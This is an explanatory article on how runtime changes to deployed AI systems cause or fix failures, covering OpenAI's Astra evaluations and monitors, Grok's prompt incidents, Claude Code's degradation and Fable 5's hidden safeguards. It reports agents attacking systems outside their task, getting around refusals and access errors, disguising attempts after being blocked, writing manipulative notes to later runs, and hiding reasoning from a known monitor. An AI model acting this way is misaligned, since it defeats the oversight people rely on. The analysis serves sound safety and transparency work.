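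Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new weights, because each model ran with its own system prompt. The monitor also judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning tends to reveal less than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, which suggests that stated awareness doesn't explain the whole drop.

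### When the test comes from the incident

A test built from an incident is likely to resemble real failures. OpenAI reported in July that improving a model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in production, although it gave no figures. But a model may learn to pass the test without losing the tendency that caused the incident, especially if the developer trains it on similar examples.

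OpenAI's next incident came in July 2026, when agents built on its models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI then built a more informative test from the benchmark's hardest problems, planting a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assigned task. OpenAI had explained before Astra's release that safeguards only observed during the test, so it measured what a model would try to do if nothing stopped it. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. According to the system card, OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not built training exercises around planted targets.

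Two more tests were created after Astra's training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. In the first, a second model refused permission for an action, and Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the obstacle was a warning or access error in the working environment, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are reasonable evidence that something in the weights improved, but that Astra still sometimes tries to get around obstacles.

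The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. Still, the results show that a score of zero on OpenAI's incident-based test did not mean Astra would stay within its task elsewhere.

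### Order, evidence and outside checks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the goblin prompt because it had found the cause too late to correct that model's training. The changes to rewards and data could only help later models. Delaying the release to retrain GPT-5.5 would have been excessive, since a stray mention of goblins does little harm. With the long-running model, OpenAI stopped access first and restored it after changing both the weights and the controls. That order made sense because a model that defeats security checks can do damage while its developer is still investigating.

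OpenAI measured the goblin habit and traced it to a particular reward, but didn't measure how well the prompt worked. It did test the correction to the long-running model, but said much less about what caused the persistence and didn't report which training had produced it. It also didn't report how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from the monitor.

Outsiders could check the goblin fix far more easily than the fix for the long-running model. They could read the instruction, remove it to see what happened, and use GPT-5.5 in other software. The long-running model was unreleased, and nobody outside OpenAI could test it or its monitor in similar ways, so the public had to rely on the company's statement that the new safeguards caught more.

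OpenAI has since promised to report misaligned behaviour sooner. In September 2026 it disclosed six further cases under a new framework. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes this as part of an effort to publish even before the company has explained or corrected the behaviour. In one case, an unreleased model working on long training tasks had written summaries that contained manipulative instructions to its own later runs. Earlier reports would give outsiders more time to ask questions, but outsiders would still have to rely on OpenAI's account of models they cannot examine.

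### Separating retraining from monitoring

OpenAI could test how much the retraining and the trajectory monitor each contributed to the July correction by running the old and retrained weights on the same tasks, each with and without the monitor. In the notation used earlier, the four conditions are (θ, φ), (θ, φ′), (θ′, φ) and (θ′, φ′), where θ′ is the retrained weights and φ′ is the controls with the monitor added.

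The experiment should count attempts separately from completed actions, because retraining is meant to reduce attempts and the monitor is meant to stop them. If a is the share of runs in which the model attempts something unwanted, and c is the share of those attempts that the monitor stops, then the share of runs that end in an unwanted action is

h = a × (1 − c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes an attempt in 10% of runs and the monitor stops 80% of them. The retrained model makes an attempt in only 4% of runs, but its attempts are harder to spot and the monitor stops half. The four results are then:

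- old weights, no monitor: 10%
- old weights, monitor: 10% × 0.2 = 2%
- new weights, no monitor: 4%
- new weights, monitor: 4% × 0.5 = 2%

The monitor would have produced the fall from 10% to 2% even with the old weights. The retraining also made the model safer, but that would show only if the monitor were switched off or failed. A developer who compared only the first and last conditions might therefore credit both corrections for the fall.

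A new model could realistically be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the main safety findings for Astra. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra about the monitor, it wrote down less of its reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught all of them. The four-way test should therefore record what the monitor has access to and whether the model has been told about the monitor.

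The experiment would also need fresh tasks alongside the replayed incidents, and many runs of each. The monitor should intervene in the conditions that include it. If it only observed, researchers could estimate how many attempts it would have stopped, but not what the model would do after being stopped. The long-running model had responded to one block by disguising its next attempt. The experiment would have to run in a sealed environment, since half of the runs would use weights that OpenAI had withdrawn as unsafe.

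OpenAI has published a table with this structure for a different runtime control. The system card reports tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions gave models opportunities to do something unintended. The control was a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The figures are the overall rates of misaligned outcomes:

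| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy to the prompt and switching from Sol to Astra together lowered the rate from 18.8% to 3.0%, a drop of 15.8 percentage points. The policy's share of that drop depends on which change is counted first. Adding the policy to Sol removes 10.8 points, and switching to Astra then removes another 5.0. Switching to Astra first removes 15.4 points, and adding the policy then removes only 0.4. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, which is a good reason to publish the rates for all four combinations of model and prompt.

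Although the overall rates don't show it, the policy still reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions, from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The July correction would allow a cleaner test than this comparison of Sol with Astra, because one model could be tested before and after retraining.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's newer, more extensive monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Monitoring also interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI has been adjusting the July system to do so less often. How far OpenAI can safely reduce these interruptions depends on how the retrained model behaves without the monitor, and the July report gives no figure for that.

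## Grok and Claude Code: when runtime changes cause the failure

Developers often use system prompts for small repairs. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude. The prompt contained many "hotfixes" for problems Anthropic had found after release. One was a statement that Donald Trump was president, which Claude could not have learned from its training data. Such changes are quick to make, but they can also break a working system. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed three public failures of its chatbot Grok on the chatbot's instructions. In 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in the software around the model.

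### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok has its own app and also runs on Musk's social network X, where it replies publicly to users who mention @grok. In February 2025, X user Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a new employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really edit Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's account implies that at least one employee could, though another X user insisted that this was impossible and that Babuschkin was doing damage control.

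On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours. Late the next day, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed the company's code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Platformer reports that xAI promised extra checks on prompt edits, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

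The July failure was worse and had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that it updated code upstream of the @grok bot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which brought deprecated instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

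To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

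xAI didn't say who had made the July update. The checks it had promised in May were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and they may not have covered a code change that altered the prompt indirectly. The monitoring was also slow to help. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot stayed up until about 3 p.m.

### Prompt or model?

xAI attributed the July failure to the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The programmer Ian Bicking found this hard to believe. In a comment that Willison, in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, reproduced, he argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, he thought, that showed xAI had been laxer about the safety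 of its model. Musk partly agreed. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post in which he said he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

Bicking and xAI could both be right. Ablations can show that certain lines were a cause of Grok's misbehavior, because it stopped when they were removed, but they can't show that a better-trained model would have misbehaved with the same lines. xAI compared the same weights without and with the deprecated instructions, (θ, φ) and (θ, φ′). Testing Bicking's argument would also require running φ′ with another company's weights. Outsiders can no longer make that comparison through xAI's API, which dropped Grok 3 in May 2026, with two weeks' notice according to Willison.

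### How well publication worked

Publishing Grok's prompts was meant to let outsiders see what xAI was asking the model to do, but this remedy largely didn't work in an early test, the July failure. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was nowhere in the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the GitHub copy by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

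The gap had already misled Willison. On 10 July, before xAI explained the failure, he searched the published prompt for a likely cause, and his best guess included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then blamed different lines and kept a reworded version of the one he had suspected. He had made a similar mistake with GPT-4o's leaked prompts, but this time the text he needed was missing.

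Even an up-to-date file might not contain the prompt that Grok receives, because xAI publishes templates that its software fills in for each conversation. One template, partly reproduced in AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, includes a sentence about searching the web unless the variable disable_search is on, and includes instructions about memory only if enable_memory is on. Those two switches allow four different prompts, and ten would allow 1,024. Someone who reads the template still doesn't know which version produced a particular answer.

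Some people also suspected that the South Africa instruction had entered through a peripheral tool rather than the main prompt, in which case publishing the prompt would not have exposed it. Grok gave one researcher what it presented as the altered text, but chatbots often make up such details, so this is weak evidence. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*). That could help outsiders check for changes in upstream code, if he does it and keeps the public copy current.

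Publishing the prompts worked better a week after the July failure. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought, and had picked up the "MechaHitler" joke from the web when they asked for its surname. xAI changed the prompts to discourage both. *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently* (Willison, 2025) links to the exact edits on GitHub, including a later one that added the words "even when asked". Anyone could see what xAI had changed and when, but couldn't tell from the edits whether the change had worked.

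The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to be required to publish their prompts, accepts that a company could get around this by training a bias into the weights. The group therefore also wants companies to publish the specifications they train their models to follow, and wants laws to protect employees who report that a published specification is false. This seems right, but publishing prompts is still useful because editing a prompt is the fastest way to make a hidden change.

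### Who publishes prompts in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared nine developers. It defines full transparency as publishing the exact prompts in use, keeping a version history and explaining the main design decisions, and none of the nine does all three. Anthropic comes closest. It publishes prompts for its web and mobile apps going back to 2024 and a log of updates, three of them for Claude Haiku 4.5, but omits the descriptions of the model's tools, which are also part of the input. The institute found no published system prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

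xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the ninth. It still has its prompts on GitHub, but in September 2026 SpaceXAI's own list of repositories gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update. (The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025.) The company had since released at least one new flagship model, Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered in August. A repository that has missed a flagship release is a historical archive and can't be used to check the current product. Willison had already described Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat systems.

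Customers who write their own system prompts may not know everything the model receives. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API. It answered correctly even when he supplied his own system prompt, so OpenAI must have been adding its own text. Another user extracted what appeared to be the hidden prompt, which also set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10.

Developers are more open about coding agents. OpenAI and Mistral have both released the code for theirs, including the prompts, and SpaceXAI did the same with Grok Build in July 2026. The release followed a privacy scandal, described in Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). Researchers had found that Grok Build was uploading users' entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes when the model needed only 192 kilobytes. The company stopped the uploads with a server-side switch,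 disable_codebase_upload, but left the upload code in the program. In theory, it could turn uploads back on without users installing anything. Users therefore can't determine from the published code alone whether uploads are on, because that depends on the switch's current setting.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains why many users had found Claude Code less capable that spring. Anthropic had made three separate changes:

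| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that dropped earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less waiting on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the high default after users said they would rather opt into lower effort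 for simple tasks.

Anthropic made the second change to save computing costs. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn, so the reasons for each edit stay in its context. The API caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but discards it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that Claude Code should clear the older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then continue as usual.

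A bug also cleared older reasoning at every later turn. Suppose a session had produced five blocks of reasoning before the break and three more afterwards. The model should have received blocks 5 to 8, but it received only block 8. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning from the turn in progress. To users, the agent seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the text sent to the API, so the cache no longer matched. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

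The third change was a runtime patch for the new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic tried to reduce this through training, prompting and changes to the program's display. One addition to the system prompt capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, saw no decline and released it with Opus 4.7. It later ran ablations on a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

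That 3% is the only measured loss in the post-mortem. Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation produced it, how much loss the caching fault caused, or how many sessions the fault affected.

### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The model's weights had not changed, but the runtime problems varied by date, which helps explain the difficulty. From 26 March to 7 April the lower effort setting and the caching fault were both active, though the fault affected only sessions that had been idle. Neither was active from 10 to 16 April, and Anthropic then added the prompt line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they had used the program and which features they relied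 on.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the caching fault. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

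A small drop in quality is hard to detect for statistical reasons too. Suppose, for example, that an agent solves 70% of coding tasks without a prompt line and 67% with it. If a developer tries each version on a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the drop itself. It would take about 1,900 tasks per version for the drop to reach twice the standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks helps, but a developer who relies on a small test could easily ship the line in good faith.

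Ablating a prompt one line at a time can miss problems caused by interactions between lines, and Anthropic says its length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. For a 30-line prompt, removing each line in turn takes 30 experiments, while testing every combination would take 2³⁰, or more than a billion. A developer can therefore check single lines routinely but has to choose which combinations to test.

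Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and added guidance that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get longer trials and gradual releases. More staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

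The prompt measures address the third fault well, since a broader evaluation eventually exposed it. Having staff use the public version is less certain to catch a fault like the second, because Anthropic missed that one even when it tested external builds. Better code review looks more promising. When Anthropic reran its review tool on the faulty code with all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now adding support for more repositories.

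### What a version record should contain

In each of these cases, the name of the model would have told an investigator almost nothing. A useful version record would need these fields:

| Field | What to record | A change it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file | GPT-4o's return to its March weights |
| Final prompt | The full text sent to the model, after the template is filled in | The old instructions that came back in Grok in July 2025 |
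| Classifiers | The version and threshold of each one | Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier |
| Settings | Effort, randomness, memory and any switches on the server | Claude Code's lower default effort |
| Tools | The tools available, their descriptions and the version of the program | The caching fix in Claude Code 2.1.101 |
| Routing | Which model answered, and whether a fallback was used | The switch of Fable 5's fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 |

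The final prompt matters more than the template because faults can arise while software is assembling the prompt. Claude Code cleared old reasoning through an ordinary API option that kept one block, so a record of that setting alone would have looked normal. An investigator would have needed the text the model received at each turn to see that earlier reasoning kept disappearing.

Keeping all of this text raises privacy problems, since it includes users' conversations. A developer could store the full text for a limited time and keep only its hash after that. Incident investigators should be able to see the whole record, but it doesn't all have to be public, because publishing a classifier's exact threshold could help people evade the classifier.

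### One model name, three changes

Suppose that a company offers a model under the same dated name throughout June. It changes three fields, one per week, and its version record shows these values on four days:

| Date | Effort | Classifier threshold | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | High | 0.80 | Version 12 |
| 5 June | Medium | 0.80 | Version 12 |
| 12 June | Medium | 0.60 | Version 12 |
| 19 June | Medium | 0.60 | Version 13 |

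The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and requests above the threshold go to a fallback model. Version 13 of the prompt adds a length limit.

On 5 June a user gets a careless bug fix. Only the effort setting has changed since 1 June, so an investigator can run the same request many times at high and medium effort and compare how often it fails. If the failure rates are similar, the change in effort probably didn't cause the careless fix.

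On 12 June another user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a poor answer from the fallback model. The record shows that the request scored 0.70, which is above the new threshold and below the old one, so the investigator can attribute the rerouting to the threshold change without rerunning anything.

On 19 June a third user gets an explanation that leaves out an important step. All three fields differ from their 1 June values, but the routing field shows that the main model answered, which rules out the threshold as the cause. The investigator can restore the old effort setting and the old prompt separately, then together. If restoring one alone reduces the failures, the change to it is a likely cause. If only restoring both helps, the two changes probably interacted.

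If the answers were labeled only with the model's name, all three would appear to come from the same unchanged system, and none could be traced. A dated public log of changes would help only if every user got each change on the same day. During a gradual release, some users have the new value of a field while others still have the old one. Three fields with two values each give eight possible systems under a single name. The company therefore needs to attach a record number to each answer that users can quote when they complain.

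### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with a file can recompute its hash. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash.

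This makes hashes useful for checking a developer's account later. If xAI had published a hash of every final prompt as it went live, it could have kept the July text private at the time and later shown it to an investigator, who could have confirmed that it matched the hash.

But a hash doesn't show how a model behaves. If a developer merges an adapter into the weights, the file's hash changes even though the model's answers stay almost exactly the same. The hash also changes if someone alters a single weight in a way that removes a safety behaviour. Both new hashes look equally random, so telling the harmless change from the dangerous one requires testing the model.

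Matching hashes for the weights don't guarantee matching behaviour either. The weights of Opus 4.6 would have had the same hash throughout the Claude Code episode, while the system around them changed repeatedly. To get the same behaviour, the settings and the hashes of all the other files would have to match too, and even then randomness could produce different answers.

A published hash also doesn't prove that the developer ran that file. Someone who uses a model only through an app or an API has no weights to hash. They have to trust the record, rely on an inspector with access to the servers, or test the model's answers for undisclosed changes.

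## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards: steering and disclosure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a runtime control that it did not intend users to notice. If a classifier detected a request for help developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less capably. Anthropic disclosed the control in one passage of a 319-page system card. Within 48 hours, after widespread protest, it had apologised and announced that a visible control would replace the hidden one.

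### From release to reversal

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage at length, though Anthropic has since rewritten it. The original covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up distributed training and designing AI chips. Anthropic told users when a cybersecurity or biology question triggered the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, but frontier AI development would trigger neither a fallback nor a notice. Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which includes adapters.

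Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect roughly 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower, but the safeguard was still not rare for them.

According to the system card, Anthropic added the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban is least effective against developers who are willing to break it.

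*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to.

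Anthropic replied that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). API customers would receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which disappointed Willison, who wanted the company to drop it.

Anthropic recorded the reversal in the card's changelog on 11 June, listing the sections it changed and a footnote it deleted about the alignment of models running under the first version. That is a better record than OpenAI kept of its GPT-4o prompt fix. But the current card no longer includes the original description, so readers must rely on other people's quotations for what Anthropic first told its customers.

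### How to steer a model

Steering is the least familiar of the methods Anthropic named. The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples that differ in one behaviour, such as flattering and plain answers to the same questions.
2. Run both groups through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v.
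4. In later runs, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.
5. Try several layers and several values of α, and keep the combination that changes the behaviour with the least damage to everything else.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that two flattering answers produce the activations (2, 1, 0.5) and (4, 1, 1.5), and two plain answers produce (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), so

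v = (3, 1, 1) − (1, 3, 1) = (2, −2, 0)

A new request now produces h = (2.5, 1.5, 0.8), and the developer wants less flattery. With α = −0.5, the activations become

h + αv = (2.5, 1.5, 0.8) − 0.5 × (2, −2, 0) = (1.5, 2.5, 0.8)

We can measure how far this moved the model by multiplying the matching entries of the activations and v, then adding up the results. The average flattering example scores 4 and the average plain one scores −4. The new request scored 2 before steering and −2 afterwards, so it crossed from the flattering side to the plain side.

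With α = −3, the activations would be (−3.5, 7.5, 0.8), for a score of −22. None of the examples scored anywhere near that, and the model's later layers would receive input quite unlike what they received in training. The text can then become repetitive or incoherent. A developer choosing α therefore has to measure unrelated abilities as well as the target behaviour.

A safeguard like Fable 5's could add αv only when a classifier has flagged the request, leaving all other answers unchanged.

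### How well steering works

Nina Rimsky and colleagues tested this method on Llama 2 chat models in 2023 and found that steering could shift behaviour further even after prompting or fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. Later comparisons have been less favourable. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which tests how well different methods can make a model work a given concept into its answers. A second model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. An answer that failed completely on any of the three scored zero overall. On two Gemma 2 models, prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Vectors made by subtracting averages scored well below both, although they were good at detecting whether a concept was present.

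AxBench tested adding something to an answer, which is easy to request in words, so it does not settle which method would suit a hidden safeguard. Covertly making a model worse at a subject is a different task. An instruction to do so might appear in the model's written reasoning or in a leaked prompt, while a steering vector leaves no text to find.

Side effects are a more serious problem. In *Persona Vectors*, also from 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models until they became malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Steering the models afterward weakened these traits, but strong steering also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test. Steering during fine-tuning, to prevent the traits from developing, lowered the scores less. In the same year, Anton Korznikov and colleagues found that steering, even in random directions, could make some models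 comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

Anthropic said that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused "repeated reasoning failures" and what looked like distress in the model. The model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguards. Anthropic had also said that it expected minimal effects beyond the intended one. It is unclear how much weaker the affected answers were.

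It is also unclear whether Anthropic used steering, because it did not say which method it deployed. The phrase "methods such as" allows for other methods, and the revised card says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". A rewritten prompt, a steering vector and a detachable adapter would all fit that description.

### Should users be told?

Anthropic's main argument for secrecy was that people can probe a visible safeguard. Attackers can use its notices to learn which wordings trigger the classifier. To withstand this probing, a visible safeguard needs a broader classifier than a hidden one, and a broader classifier catches more innocent requests. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

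In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi accepts this reasoning but thinks the decision was a bad mistake. A hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests can still worry everyone who works close to the forbidden subject, because any odd answer might be deliberate. He would rather have a clear fallback in ten times as many cases than have users worry about 3% of their queries.

Hiding the safeguard also kept researchers from reporting its mistakes, because they didn't know when the classifier had flagged a request. Users can now report a mistaken fallback with a thumbs-down, the feedback command in Claude Code or an appeal form, and Anthropic says these reports help it tune the classifiers. Without such reports, Anthropic would have had difficulty correcting its belief that false positives were very rare if it was wrong.

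Secrecy may also have been least useful against the developers Anthropic was most concerned about. Zvi reports that the main targets were foreign adversaries. A well-funded lab that trains frontier models could have run the same tasks many times under different wordings and looked for a drop in quality, though this would have been slower than reading a notice. A graduate student with one disappointing answer could not have made that comparison.

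Another objection is that Anthropic could train a model to follow a published rule and then override it at runtime. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, tells Claude to make clear where it is failing to help and not to hold back deceptively. Forethought warns that a company could also use a runtime override to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, perhaps only for members of one political party or for a single person.

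Zvi notes in Anthropic's defence that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answers through training, and users usually can't tell when this happens. But training affects everyone who uses the model, so anyone can test for its effects. A conditional runtime patch might affect only a few customers, and nobody else could reproduce what they saw.

Anthropic did disclose that the safeguard existed, but it didn't notify customers when the safeguard acted on a particular request. One compromise would be to send each customer a monthly count of how many of their requests had been flagged. Attackers would learn much less from a monthly total than from immediate notices, while a customer with no interest in frontier models would know to complain.

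### What one strange answer proves

If Anthropic had said nothing, a tester would first have needed to trigger the safeguard. When 0.03% of requests are affected, the chance of meeting at least one in n random requests is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

A tester's chance of triggering the safeguard at least once reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. A tester who suspected which subject triggers it could need far fewer. If 30% of questions about pretraining pipelines triggered the safeguard, nine such questions would give about the same chance. These figures assume that the classifier uses only the request. If it also used the customer's identity or past activity, a tester with a new account might never trigger the safeguard.

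Noticing the altered answer is harder, because models often give poor answers for ordinary reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaltered answer disappoints the user 5% of the time and an altered one does so 80% of the time. For a random request, the probability that a disappointing answer was altered is

(0.0003 × 0.8) / (0.0003 × 0.8 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. If the user works on a subject where half of all requests are flagged, the probability rises to 94%. The same bad answer can therefore be almost meaningless for one user and strong evidence for another, and neither can know which position they are in without knowing what the classifier looks for.

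A tester needs repeated comparisons to get better evidence. If the safeguard cut the success rate on a set of tasks from 70% to 50%, the tester would need about 46 tasks in each condition for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The obvious comparison is between the same weights with and without the safeguard, but ordinary users can't turn the safeguard off. They could instead write each task in two equally hard versions, one about training a language model and the other about something like processing weather data. A consistent gap would suggest that the subject was affecting the quality of the answers, although the model might just be better at weather data.

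*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) uses a similar idea to look for companies that secretly lengthen answers to bill for more text. The tester asks each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. A normal service should then give a clearly longer answer, while a service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. The tester compares the two answers to each question, so no honest copy of the model is needed. Because a company might pad only some answers, the tester combines results from many questions before judging the service.

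### Watching a service for changes

Several groups have developed statistical tests for a related problem, in which a company changes a model without telling its customers. One of the cheapest comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Before a model produces a word or part of a word, called a token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Some services reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. The tester sends the single letter "x" many times, asks for one token in reply, and averages the log probability of each candidate. The gap between two periods is

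S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 to −0.7, −1.3 and −2.3, then S = (0.2 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.17.

These values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the servers process many users' requests together. To check whether a gap is unusual, the tester pools the replies from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates S. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits produce a gap that large, chance is a poor explanation.

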